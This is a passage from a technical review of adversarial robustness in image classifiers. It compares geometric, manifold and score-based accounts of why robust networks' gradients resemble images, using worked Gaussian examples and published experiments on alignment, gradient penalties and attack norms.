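The geometric accounts make the same prediction here. In the earlier example, the second pixel was always zero, and the weights (0.6, 0.8) put the boundary at a distance of 3 from a class mean at (5, 0). The off-manifold share of the gradient's squared length is 0.8², or 64%. Setting the second weight to zero removes both this share and the tilt, and increases the distance to 5. Because the images lie in the subspace, a normal-aligned gradient would too, as would the difference between an image and its transport counterpart.

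An experiment that removes sensitivity outside such a subspace therefore can't distinguish the manifold account from the boundary-tilting account. Melamed and her coauthors projected MNIST onto 32 dimensions and trained three-layer networks on the projected data. Starting with smaller first-layer weights made the networks more robust to attacks outside the subspace but had almost no effect on their robustness to attacks within it. This result fits both accounts equally well.

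But keeping the weights in the span of the data doesn't remove every tilt. The most tilted weights that Tanay and Griffin found on unprocessed MNIST digits relied on directions of low but nonzero variance, and the accounts disagree about those directions.

### Where they part: signal with little variance

For two equally common Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance Σ, all the relevant gradients have simple formulas. The log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two class probabilities, is the logit difference of a Bayes-optimal classifier. Its gradient is

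∇log [p(1|x) / p(−1|x)] = 2Σ⁻¹μ,

and the score of the first class is

∇log p(x|1) = Σ⁻¹(μ − x).

The log-odds gradient is the same for every image, but the class score depends on the image and is zero at the class mean. A large margin for typical images instead favors μ itself.

In the two-pixel example from the class-difference account, μ is (1, 0.1) and the variances are 1 and 0.01. The log-odds gradient is (2, 20) at every image. The class score is (−0.5, 5) at the image (1.5, 0.05) and (0.5, −10) at the image (0.5, 0.2). The saliency map would be much brighter at the second pixel for a classifier that reproduced the true densities, but ten times brighter at the first for a classifier with the largest typical margin. Comparing gradients at pixels with low-variance signal is therefore the clearest test of whether robust gradients approximate scores or class differences.

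The manifold account's prediction depends on what counts as the manifold. If the manifold is the whole plane, the account allows both gradients. If the second direction counts as off-manifold because its variance is only 0.01, then 99% of the squared length of the Bayes-optimal gradient is off the manifold, and off-manifold robustness conflicts with Bayes-optimality.

The example also shows a weakness in how Srinivas and colleagues measure alignment. They can't compute the Bayes-optimal gradient for photographs, so they compare robust gradients with a score, reasoning that both lie on the same manifold. But two vectors can lie on the same manifold and point in different directions. In the Gaussian case, the class score averages to zero over the images of its own class, so on average it has no component along the log-odds gradient.

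### How smoothing narrows the gap

Adding independent noise to images blurs their density. *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing* (2023) expresses this as a convolution of the image density with the noise density. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² at each pixel, the covariance of each class becomes Σ + σ²I, and the log-odds gradient becomes

2(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹μ.

When c = σ², this matches the direction of the best linear classifier under a Euclidean attack, as in the class-difference account. Whether the score account conflicts with the class-difference account therefore depends partly on which density the score belongs to. The two disagree about low-variance signal if it is the raw density, but their log-odds gradients agree if the density is suitably blurred.

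In this example, noise changes the gradient's direction only when the classifier is trained on noisy images. Averaging the original classifier's predictions over noise leaves the gradient along Σ⁻¹μ, because every prediction depends on the image only through that direction. The same 2023 paper equates the best classifier for noisy images with the original best classifier averaged over noise, but the two differ here.

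The class scores remain different even after heavy blurring. When σ is large, the score of the first class is close to (μ − x)/σ², which contains a negative copy of the photograph. *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (2020) describes a similar effect for a mixture of two round Gaussians, where the best denoiser shrinks a noisy point and moves it towards the nearer class mean.

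Blurring affects the existing evidence because Srinivas and colleagues took their scores from diffusion models, image generators trained to remove noise. If D(x, σ) is the model's denoised version of x, the score of the blurred density is (D(x, σ) − x)/σ². They used σ = 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 1.2 for a reduced ImageNet because the estimated scores looked best at those levels. They found that the similarity between robust gradients and these scores peaks at an intermediate level of robustness. The Gaussian model could produce such a peak without any manifold, because as c increases, the robust gradient turns toward the log-odds gradient for a fixed σ², matches it exactly when c = σ², and then turns away.

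Blurring, which replaces each training image with a narrow Gaussian bump, also lets us apply the score account when the training images are too sparse to form a manifold. Near a training image a, the log-odds gradient is approximately (a − z)/σ², where z is the nearest training image of the other class. If a is (3, 4) and z is (4, 2), the gradient points along (−1, 2), while a normal-aligned gradient would point along (3, 4). This resembles the transport account, except that z is the nearest image of the other class instead of the one the transport plan chooses.

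### Predictions compared

Under an ℓ∞ attack, the margin of a linear classifier without a bias is |⟨x, w⟩| divided by the sum of the absolute values of its weights. This margin is largest when all the weight is on the brightest pixels. Etmann and colleagues left the effect of the norm open.

The row on shifts covers the case where researchers add a constant to every pixel and then retrain. Subtracting 3.5 turns the training image (3, 4) into (−0.5, 0.5), so a normal-aligned gradient would turn by 82 degrees. Class differences, tangent spaces and scores move with the data and keep their directions.

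In the table, S marks a prediction stated in an account's source papers, and D marks a new inference from the account's formulas. The class-difference column includes boundary tilting.

| Question | Margin | Class difference | Transport | Normal alignment | Manifold | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the map of a single image show? | More of the image where the margin is larger (S) | The same pattern for every image, if the classifier is linear (D) | The image minus its counterpart (S) | A copy of the image, if it is a training image (S) | Only directions in the tangent space at the image (S) | The change that makes the image more typical of its class (D) |
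| What if robustness increases without limit? | Alignment keeps rising (S) | The gradient settles on the class difference (S) | No change once training reaches the ideal (D) | Still a copy of the training image (D) | The best maps come at an intermediate level (S) | The match with any fixed score peaks, then falls (D) |
| What if the attack changes from Euclidean to ℓ∞? | The brightest pixels dominate (D) | Small class differences disappear (D) | The pixels that differ most from the counterpart dominate (D) | The brightest pixels dominate, if the limit on the gradient changes to match (D) | Same target (D) | Same target (D) |
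| What if every pixel shifts by a constant? | Alignment changes (S) | No change (D) | No change (D) | The gradient follows the shifted image (D) | No change (D) | No change (D) |
| Does irrelevant background appear? | Yes, as part of the image (D) | It fades as robustness grows (D) | Only where the counterpart's background differs (D) | Yes, as part of the training image (D) | No (S) | Yes in a class score, but it cancels in the log-odds if independent of the signal (D) |
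| What if the data have no manifold? | No change (D) | No change (D) | No change (D) | The gradient copies the training image (S) | No prediction (D) | No prediction without blurring; with it, a difference between nearby training images (D) |

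## Do robustness and alignment rise together?

According to the margin account, a network's gradients should become better aligned with its input images as its margins grow, unless the extra margin comes from biases. Etmann and colleagues tested this by training networks with gradient penalties of different strengths. On average, alignment rose with robustness, but on MNIST it leveled off, and on ImageNet the relationship disappeared when they compared individual images instead of networks. Other researchers have instead trained networks to have aligned gradients and then checked whether this made them robust.

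### Averages over a thousand images

For MNIST, Etmann and his coauthors trained 16 networks with penalty strengths from 10 to 180,000, stopping before the networks began to degenerate. For ImageNet, they fine-tuned an ordinary ResNet-50 for 35 epochs at seven strengths between 10⁴ and 10⁷.

They then attacked 1,000 validation images per network in three ways: a line search along the loss gradient, a Euclidean version of PGD, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the class. They also computed the linearized margin, which needs one gradient per class, or a thousand for each ImageNet image.

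The line search sometimes produced extreme values, so the comparison uses medians. On ImageNet, the median alignment α rose with the median margin for every attack used, apparently more than proportionally. On MNIST, it rose and then flattened out among the most robust networks.

Shorter gradients can't produce this rise directly, because α uses the gradient scaled to length one. But Etmann and colleagues used the same method to make all the networks robust, and they left open whether other methods would give the same curves.

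The ImageNet networks may also have covered only a modest range of robustness. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) applied a gradient penalty to a ResNet-50 with ReLUs, the type of network that Etmann and his coauthors had fine-tuned. Its accuracy on clean images fell sharply and its accuracy under attack barely improved. When they replaced the ReLUs with a smooth function, the penalty worked about as well as adversarial training. They penalized the sum of the gradient's absolute values instead of its squared length, so the comparison with Etmann's networks is loose.

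### Image by image

If a distant decision boundary forces the gradient to align with the image, then within a single network, the images with the largest margins should have the best-aligned gradients. Etmann and colleagues found a strong correlation between margin and alignment on MNIST, but none in any of their ImageNet networks. Error in the linear approximation doesn't explain the missing correlation, since the linearized margin closely tracked the Carlini–Wagner distance on both datasets.

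The median can rise without such a correlation because α ignores the sign of the inner product. On ImageNet, the signed inner product of the image and the normalized gradient had a median of about zero, so the gradient pointed away from the image about as often as towards it. The median of α then measures how widely the signed products spread around zero. If the products for five images are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the median absolute value is 1. Doubling all five raises it to 2, but the gradients still point away from their images as often as towards them.

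The ImageNet curve may therefore have little to do with resemblance. Most of the power in natural images is at low spatial frequencies, so a gradient with more coarse structure would tend to have an inner product of larger magnitude with any photograph, even one the network has never processed. The gradients of robust networks do seem to have more coarse structure. A simple control is to pair each gradient with a different image and recompute α. If the curve stayed the same, the rise would reflect the smoothness of the gradients and not their resemblance to particular images.

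Etmann and his coauthors say these observations also hold well for the binarized alignment α†. If the median of α† is also zero, that is a bigger problem for the margin account. In a bias-free network, the inner product of the image with g†, the gradient of the logit difference, equals the predicted class's lead and can't be negative. With a median of zero, the biases in these ImageNet networks would have to contribute more than the entire lead for about half of the images.

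### What the bias term explains

In a ReLU network with biases, the lead is the image's contribution ⟨x, g†⟩ plus an intercept β†. Etmann and colleagues measured the balance between them in two ways.

The upper bound on the margin is α† + |β†|/‖g†‖. On ImageNet, the fraction of this bound that comes from α† rose from below 0.55 in the least robust network to almost 0.85 in the most robust. On MNIST, the fraction was close to 1 at first and then fell steeply.

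The other was to divide the median size of ⟨x, g†⟩ by the median lead. The paper mistakenly reports a rise from about 40% to almost 100% for MNIST, but the accompanying figure shows this rise for ImageNet. The paper's next paragraph also contradicts the MNIST claim, reporting that the MNIST ratio stays near 1 until the median linearized margin reaches about 2.4 and then quickly drops below 0.5.

The drop explains why the MNIST curve flattens, since alignment stops rising at about the margin where the drop occurs. Suppose the image supplies the whole lead at a margin of 2.4, so that α† is also 2.4. If the margin then doubles to 4.8 while the image's share falls to half, the network is more robust but α† stays at 2.4, because the extra distance comes from the intercept.

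On ImageNet the image's share rises instead, which would make alignment grow faster than the margin. If the margin doubled while the image's share rose from 40% to 100%, α† would increase fivefold. Etmann and his coauthors conjecture that the penalty made the ImageNet networks closer to linear, whereas the MNIST networks were already simple and needed larger intercepts to become more robust.

The bias term explains the missing correlation on ImageNet less well. A large intercept that varies from image to image would certainly hide the relationship in the less robust networks. But if α† made up 85% of the bound for a typical image, the margin would be within about 18% of α†, and the correlation would be obvious. The fractions probably summarize medians, which can hide large differences between images. For the ordinary α, another possible explanation is the mismatch between the gradient of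 one logit and the gradient of the difference between logits. Even so, the theory fits the averages much better than the individual images.

### Three regimes of robustness

Srinivas and colleagues found that another kind of alignment, between a network's gradient and the class score, doesn't keep rising as robustness increases. They measured it with LPIPS, which passes two images through a separate network and compares the internal responses. This matches human judgments of similarity better than comparing pixels does.

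They divide their networks into three regimes:

| Regime | Sensitivity | Accuracy | Similarity between gradient and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Higher off the manifold than along it | High | Low but rising |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Lower off the manifold than along it | High | Highest |
| Excessive robustness | Low in both kinds of direction | Falls sharply | Falling |

On CIFAR-10, the similarity peaked at an intermediate level of robustness for the gradient penalty, training with noise and adversarial training. It also rose and then fell on a version of ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. On full-size ImageNet it only rose, but that experiment used existing robust networks, and no excessively robust ones were trained. The evidence doesn't fully support the name "Bayes-aligned", because none of these networks could be compared with a Bayes-optimal classifier.

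This peak doesn't yet contradict a steady rise in α, because the two studies compare the gradient with different things. The two-pixel Gaussian example from the class-difference account, in which robust training adds c to both variances, shows that both can happen in the same classifiers. The table below compares the gradient with the average image of the first class and with the log-odds gradient of a density blurred by noise of variance 0.1. (The log-odds gradient stands in for the class score, which varies from image to image.)

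| Added variance c | Cosine with the average image | Cosine with the blurred log-odds gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.83 |
| Without limit | 1.00 | 0.77 |

Alignment with the average image keeps rising, while the match with the blurred density rises and then falls.

The ranges also differ. Etmann and colleagues stopped the MNIST series before the networks degenerated, so they may never have reached the regime where Srinivas and colleagues saw the decline.

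### Both measures on the same networks

Researchers could test whether alignment rises steadily with robustness or peaks by training one series of networks that spans all three regimes and computing every measure on the same test images. The two studies compare the gradient with different targets (the image or the score) and use different measures (an inner product of pixels or LPIPS), so a good test would use both measures to compare the gradient with each target.

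If similarity to the image also peaked under LPIPS, the choice of measure would explain the disagreement. If only similarity to the score peaked, the disagreement would come from comparing gradients with different targets, the image and the score. Researchers could then repeat the comparison with scores from several noise levels. In the Gaussian model, the peak moves to more robust networks as the blur increases.

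The test should also record the signed inner product, the intercept and the alignment with other, randomly chosen images. If α fell while the linearized margin kept growing, then by the decomposition the intercept would have to account for the difference, as on MNIST. If both fell, stronger training would have stopped producing larger margins. That could easily happen in the excessive regime, where a classifier's outputs are nearly constant and the gap between its top two class scores may shrink as fast as its gradient.

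### Training for alignment directly

Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that one property causes the other. If alignment itself makes networks robust, rewarding it during training should work without any attacks. Etmann and colleagues suggested adding the penalty

λ ( ‖x‖² ‖g‖² − ⟨x, g⟩² ),

where g is the gradient of a logit. The penalty is zero when g is parallel to the image. If δ is the angle between them, it equals λ‖x‖²‖g‖² sin²δ, so a network can reduce it either by turning the gradient or by shortening it. Halving the length cuts the penalty to a quarter without changing the direction at all. They warned that any gain in robustness might come from this shortening.

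The confound is serious because shortening the gradient can, by itself, make a network nearly as robust as adversarial training does. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin Transformer, a modern image classifier with smooth activation functions, on ImageNet with only a penalty on the length of the loss gradient. They tested it with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, some of which don't use gradients, and let the attacks change each pixel value by up to 4/255. The network kept 51.6% accuracy, compared with 56.1% for adversarial training and zero for ordinary training. Its gradients also looked like the input images, although the objective had no term for their direction.

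Adversarial training also shortens gradients. In publicly available networks of the same architecture, the average size of the loss gradient was 3,892 after ordinary training and 37 after adversarial training. An experiment that makes gradients resemble those of a robust network could easily shorten them as well.

### Copying the gradients of a robust network

In *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) used the saliency maps of an adversarially trained network as targets for training a new one. They smoothed the maps with SmoothGrad and set the weaker values to zero. The training objective rewarded the cosine between the new network's gradient and the target map and penalized the gradient's length.

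The experiment included two controls because the length penalty could explain any improvement. One network was trained with a penalty on the length of every logit's gradient and no target map. The other was trained with target maps whose pixels had been randomly shuffled, which kept the length penalty but removed the recognizable image. The table gives accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, with a budget of 0.2 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

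| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.3% | 0.0% |
| Shuffled target maps | 54.4% | 1.9% |
| Length penalty only | 60.6% | 2.5% |
| Target maps from a robust network | 66.9% | 14.3% |
| Adversarial training of the target network | 73.0% | 25.4% |

On MNIST, shuffled maps gave 45 of the 58 percentage points gained with the real ones. Noack and colleagues attribute those 45 points to shorter gradients. On CIFAR-10, shuffled maps hardly helped against this attack, so most of the gain came from the maps' content. But at half the attack budget, the network with shuffled maps kept 29.2% accuracy and the one with real maps 46.6%, so even on CIFAR-10 the share of the gain that comes from the maps' content depends on attack strength.

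They also shuffled between 10% and 100% of the pixels in the MNIST maps. As the proportion increased, the network became less robust even though its gradients became shorter. They take this as evidence that gradient length can't be the whole explanation, which seems right. It is weaker evidence that length was unimportant, because the margin depends on the gradient's length relative to the predicted class's lead, not on its raw length.

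Sarkar, Gali and colleagues (2021), in *Get Fooled for the Right Reason*, also trained a network to copy a robust network's saliency maps, but required a closer match. They minimized the squared distance between the two networks' maps and added a discriminator, a small network trained to tell the maps apart. In a second phase, they kept only the most important pixels of the target map, reducing the share in steps from 90% to 50%, and trained the network so that its loss gradient matched the remaining pixels.

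On CIFAR-10, the network reached 90.6% accuracy on clean images and 54.7% under AutoAttack, compared with reported figures of 87.3% and 44.0% for standard adversarial training. The method's own training took 10–20% as long as adversarial training, but the method first needs an adversarially trained network to copy.

This experiment can't separate the effect of direction from that of length, because the squared distance is small only when the maps match in both. Removing the distance term from the objective lowered accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 59.6% to 41.4%, while removing the discriminator lowered it only to 54.8%.

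The quality of the source network also mattered. Sarkar and colleagues tried one that had adversarial training on a different dataset and then ordinary training on CIFAR-10. A network trained to copy its maps reached only 46.6% accuracy under the same PGD attack. The source network's maps looked worse and it was presumably less robust, so the result is compatible both with a benefit from alignment and with a transfer of robustness from the source.

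### Targets that owe nothing to robust training

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, object that copying a robust network is circular, because the target maps already contain the results of adversarial training. They made their targets without any robust classifier. Their objective adds the following to the ordinary loss:

λ Σⱼ [ 1 − cos(∇Ψⱼ(x), tⱼ(x)) ],

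where Ψⱼ is the logit of class j and tⱼ(x) is the target direction for that class. The sum covers every class, not only the correct one. Because it uses only cosines, the added term doesn't directly reward short gradients.

Three of the targets have the form r − x, which points from the training image x to a representative r of class j. The representative is an arbitrary image of the class, the average of all its images, or the image nearest to x in a limited sample of them. The fourth target comes from a diffusion model and is the score of class j minus the score of all images together, both at a medium noise level. By Bayes' rule, this difference is the gradient of the log-probability of class j given the noisy image.

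They tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, using a Euclidean budget of 0.5 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Training or target | Clean images | Euclidean attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One arbitrary image per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Nearest image of the class | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
| Difference of scores | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
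| Adversarial training, Euclidean | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

All four targets made the network much more robust, and raising λ increased both the visible alignment and the robustness. The difference of scores worked best and even beat adversarial training when the dataset was small. On STL, which has 5,000 training images, accuracy under the Euclidean attack was 66.0% with this target and 46.0% with Euclidean adversarial training.

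These results are the best evidence that the direction of the gradient matters, but they don't test α, because none of the targets is the image itself. The class-average target is closer to the class-difference account. If the gradient of each logit were exactly k(rⱼ − x), with the same k for every class, the gradient of the difference between logits i and j would be k(rᵢ − rⱼ). The image cancels, leaving the difference between the class averages, which is the weight vector of a nearest-centroid classifier. The network can't have matched its targets exactly, because a nearest-centroid classifier is linear and would fall far short of 81% on CIFAR-10.

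Surprisingly, one arbitrary image per class worked about as well as the average, even though the difference between a random truck and a random horse is a poor description of what separates the two classes. Perhaps any smooth target suppresses the noise in the gradient, whatever it depicts. If so, the same targets with shuffled pixels should work much worse. But smoothness can't be the full explanation, because in a vision transformer the arbitrary-image target gave only 15.5% under the Euclidean attack, compared with 61.0% for the difference of scores.

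### Can length and direction be separated?

Although the objective of Ganz and colleagues does not depend on the gradient's length, training could still shorten the gradient as a side effect. In a bias-free network, the lead equals ‖x‖ ‖g†‖ cos δ, where δ is now the angle between the image and g†, so if alignment increases and the lead stays the same, the gradient must get shorter. In the earlier example with the image (3, 4), turning the gradient from (3, −1) to (0.6, 0.8) aligns it with the image and keeps the lead at 5, but also shortens the gradient from 3.16 to 1. With the lead fixed, better alignment and a shorter gradient are the same change, so the larger margin cannot be attributed to one rather than the other.

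In a network with biases, robustness and alignment need not rise together, because the intercept can account for part of the lead. But to first order, robustness to Euclidean attacks depends only on the linearized margin. If two networks have the same linearized margin, better alignment can help only by making the linear approximation hold further from the image. A direct test would match networks by linearized margin and then compare the length of the perturbation a strong attack needs to change the prediction. The experiments on copied maps compared raw gradient lengths, which can't show whether alignment helps in this way.

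More recent studies have not run this test, but some also reward the gradient's direction without penalizing its length. For example, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained ImageNet classifiers to concentrate their gradients on the edges in each image, and report a significant gain in robustness. Edges are arguably closer to what people notice in a saliency map than the raw pixel values that enter α.

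The closest recent test of α itself is by Lin and colleagues (2025), who rewarded the cosine between the loss gradient and the image. Besides the gains over adversarial training already described, they report that DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly linearizes the network, needed perturbations 20 to 30 times longer than before. Such a large factor calls for caution because their training makes the loss gradient parallel to the image, and they report that the network largely filters out perturbations in that direction. An attack that follows the gradient may therefore perturb the image in a harmless direction and miss a shorter perturbation that would succeed. They also counted only test images that all the compared networks classified correctly, so their percentages aren't comparable with those of Ganz and his coauthors. For tabular data, Walker and colleagues increased alignment but improved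 robustness only slightly.

Weak attacks can make a model look more robust than it is. JARN, an earlier method introduced by Alvin Chan and colleagues in 2020, trains the loss gradient to resemble the input image. In the comparison by Sarkar and colleagues, a version of JARN kept 67.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a single-step attack. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% with five PGD steps, 27.6% with ten, 15.5% with twenty, and 0.26% under AutoAttack.

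## Does the norm of the attack shape the saliency map?

The margin account connects the gradient to the image by measuring distance in the Euclidean norm. But researchers often train networks against ℓ∞ attacks, which limit the largest change to any pixel value. Changing the norm changes the margin, and the weights that maximize the new margin can look quite different. If geometry shapes the gradient, training on the same images against attacks in a different norm should produce saliency maps with a different structure.

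### Margins in other norms

Suppose a linear classifier has the output ⟨x, w⟩ + b, and an attacker can add any perturbation e whose norm is at most r. The attacker can change the output by at most r‖w‖\*, where

‖w‖\* = max { ⟨w, e⟩ : ‖e‖ ≤ 1 }

is the dual norm of w. The attack reaches the boundary when r‖w‖\* equals the size of the output, so the margin is

ρ(x) = |⟨x, w⟩ + b| / ‖w‖\*.

Mangasarian (1997) used this kind of formula in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane* to find planes that separate two sets of points. For a network with several classes, the linearized margin is the logit difference divided by the dual norm of its gradient.

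The Euclidean norm is its own dual. An ℓ∞ attacker does best by changing every pixel by the full amount, up or down according to the sign of its weight, so the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights (the ℓ1 norm). An ℓ1 attack limits the sum of the absolute changes, so the attacker does best by putting the whole change into the pixel with the largest absolute weight, and the dual norm is that absolute weight.

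The earlier image (2, 1), with weights (3, 4) and an output of 10, had a Euclidean margin of 2. Its ℓ∞ margin is 10/7, or about 1.43, and its ℓ1 margin is 10/4 = 2.5.

### The best weights for one image

Take the three-pixel image x = (3, 1, 0.5) and a classifier without a bias. By the definition of the dual norm, ⟨x, w⟩ is at most ‖x‖ ‖w‖\*, so the margin can't exceed the length of the image in the attack's norm. The table gives the margins for three sets of weights, each of which reaches this limit for one type of attack.

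| Weights | Euclidean margin | ℓ∞ margin | ℓ1 margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0.5) | 3.20 | 2.28 | 3.42 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 2.60 | 1.50 | 4.50 |

Euclidean attacks favor weights proportional to the image, as in the margin account. Under ℓ∞ attacks, a unit of weight adds the same amount to the dual norm at every pixel but contributes most to the output at the brightest pixel, so all the weight goes there. Under ℓ1 attacks, only the largest weight counts towards the dual norm, so the others can be raised to the same level without increasing the norm.

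### Many images at once

The weights of a real classifier can't be chosen to suit a single image. Suppose (3, 1, 0.5) belongs to one class and (3, 0, 0.25) to the other. The brightest pixel is now useless because it is the same in both images. With the bias set so that the boundary is equally far from both images, each margin is half of ⟨w, d⟩/‖w‖\*, where d = (0, 1, 0.25) is the difference between them. The best weights are (0, 1, 0.25) for Euclidean attacks and (0, 1, 0) for ℓ∞ attacks. For ℓ1 attacks they are (0, 1, 1), although the first weight could be anything between −1 and 1 without changing either margin.

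For larger datasets, *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) restates a known result from robust optimization. If a linear classifier can separate the data, the classifier that maximizes the smallest margin also has the smallest dual norm of the weights among those whose output is at least 1 on the correct side for every image. For ℓ∞ attacks, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, and minimizing it tends to make the weights sparse, meaning that most are zero or close to it. How sparse they become depends on how many pixels the classifier needs to separate the data.

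Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) tested the ℓ1 case in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*. They used spam and malicious PDF files, where an attacker tries to change as few words or keywords as possible. They compared SVMs with different weight penalties. The one that withstood these attacks best penalized only the largest weight, which spread its weights evenly.

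The same preference should carry over to deep networks, at least for small attacks. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) extends the first-order argument behind the gradient penalty to other norms. By this argument, training on small attacks approximately penalizes the dual norm of the loss gradient.

Lunk and colleagues prove a related result for two-layer ReLU networks with two classes. As the training set and the network grow, and the attack budget and weight decay shrink at matching rates, the networks approach a classifier that minimizes the ordinary loss. Among all such classifiers, it has the smallest combination of the gradient's average dual norm and a measure of how large the network's weights need to be. The theorem's training objective is closely related to standard adversarial training but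 generally not identical to it.

### Replies from the score and manifold accounts

The score at an image depends only on the data, so it doesn't predict that the saliency map will change with the attack norm.

A score theorist could reply that each attack norm corresponds to a different blurred density. Training against a Euclidean attack might resemble blurring the data with noise spread over a ball, while an ℓ∞ attack might correspond to noise spread over a cube. The two blurred densities would have different scores.

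This reply works only if the shape of the noise matters. Uniform noise over an ℓ2, ℓ∞ or ℓ1 ball has the same variance at every pixel and no correlation between pixels. If the density is smooth on the scale of the noise, the blurred density depends mainly on that variance, so noise of equal variance gives nearly the same score whatever its shape. Near a thin manifold the density isn't smooth, so the reply is more plausible there.

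The manifold account has difficulty with other norms because its main argument splits a squared Euclidean penalty into on-manifold and off-manifold parts, and other norms don't split this way. Suppose all the images lie on the line through the origin and (3, 1, 0.5). For given outputs on these images, the gradient with the smallest dual norm lies along the line for Euclidean attacks, along (1, 0, 0) for ℓ∞ attacks, and along (1, 1, 1) for ℓ1 attacks. The off-manifold share of the gradient's squared length is 0%, 12% and 34%, respectively.

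A manifold theorist could concede this and point out that the manifold account limits the gradient to a tangent space but doesn't specify its direction within that space. The attack norm could determine the direction, with ℓ∞ attacks favoring sparse directions and ℓ1 attacks favoring spread-out ones. The geometric and manifold accounts would then each provide part of the explanation.

### Sparser maps after ℓ∞ training

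Most of the evidence concerns sparsity, which researchers often measure with the Gini index. The index is 0 when all values in a map have the same size and close to 1 when a single value dominates. The best weights in the three-pixel example score 0.37 for Euclidean attacks, 0.67 for ℓ∞ attacks and 0 for ℓ1 attacks. Gaussian noise scores about 0.41.

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, first analyzed single-layer networks. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the loss depends on

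ε‖w‖₁ − y⟨w, x⟩,

so the sum of absolute weights appears explicitly. They studied one training step on a group of features that are independent of the rest once the label is known. On average, the step shrinks the group's weights if the features' average association with the label is weaker than ε. The Gaussian formula in the class-difference account has the same threshold, below which a feature's weight is zero.

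They then compared ℓ∞ adversarial training with ordinary training plus an ℓ1 penalty on the network's weights. The table gives the increase in the Gini index over ordinary training, with the loss of accuracy in parentheses.

| Dataset | Classifier | ℓ∞ adversarial training | ℓ1 penalty on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Convolutional network | 0.06 (0.8%) | 0.004 (0.4%) |
| Fashion-MNIST | Convolutional network | 0.06 (4.7%) | 0.008 (3.4%) |
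| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional network | 0.081 (0.57%) | 0.022 (1.51%) |
| Mushroom | Logistic regression | 0.06 (2.5%) | 0.06 (2.6%) |
| Spambase | Logistic regression | 0.17 (0.9%) | 0.15 (0.1%) |

The contrast between the two kinds of classifier fits the dual-norm explanation. In logistic regression, the weights determine the direction of the gradient, so both methods limit nearly the same thing, whereas in a deep network a penalty on the weights only loosely controls the gradient. However, some of the maps' sparsity comes from the image itself, because the maps are integrated gradients, which multiply an averaged gradient by the difference between the image and a baseline.

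Bhusal and colleagues also measured plain gradients. After ℓ∞ training, their Gini index rose from 0.54 to 0.74 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10. On the ten-class subset of ImageNet it rose only from 0.51 to 0.53, perhaps because the attack budget was 1/255 instead of 0.1.

When Bhusal and his coauthors added Gaussian noise to an image without changing the prediction, the sparser maps of adversarially trained networks changed less than the maps of ordinary ones. But adversarial training worsened relative output stability, which compares the relative change in the map with the change in the logits. Lower scores are better, and the score rose from 11.03 to 13.12 on Fashion-MNIST, from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.74 to 2.88 on the ImageNet subset.

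The second measure could worsen even if the maps changed no more than before. It divides the change at each pixel by that pixel's original gradient value, so the near-zero values in a sparse map can inflate it. It also divides by the change in the logits, which robust training tends to reduce.

People look for more than sparsity in a map. Bhusal and colleagues also trained networks adversarially with a block that blurs the output of an early layer. This kept nearly all the sparsity and improved relative output stability. When participants compared maps side by side, 58% found those from the networks with the blur easiest to understand, 27% chose those from ordinary adversarial training, and 15% chose those from standard training. Participants often described the maps from adversarial training without the blur as sharp but incomplete.

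The results of both studies match the prediction for ℓ∞ attacks, but neither study shows whether the norm matters, because neither includes networks trained against attacks in another norm. Robust training in any norm might make the maps sparser if it removed noise and left only the edges of objects.

### Experiments that change the norm

In *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024) chose the attack according to the structure they wanted in the gradient. They used ℓ∞ attacks to encourage sparsity pixel by pixel. For sparsity patch by patch, they divided the image into patches and limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation in each one, which penalizes the sum of the gradient's lengths over the patches.

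The researchers trained EfficientNet classifiers on the ten-class ImageNet subset with single-step attacks. Two of the networks had almost the same accuracy, 84.1% with ℓ∞ attacks and 83.8% with patch-based attacks, but their Gini indexes were 0.62 and 0.53. Ordinary training gave 0.47. The lower score for patch-based attacks makes sense, since these attacks don't favor individual pixels within a patch. But they didn't measure sparsity by patch, so it isn't clear that the patch-based attacks produced the intended structure.

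In the same work, however, Gong and colleagues found that networks trained with different norms on a simple artificial dataset had similar-looking maps, all much better than those from ordinary training. On the ImageNet subset, penalizing the gradient's norm directly didn't produce structured maps, which they attribute to the difficulty of optimizing the penalty. To first order, the penalty and the attack should have the same effect, so the first-order argument must leave out something important about training.

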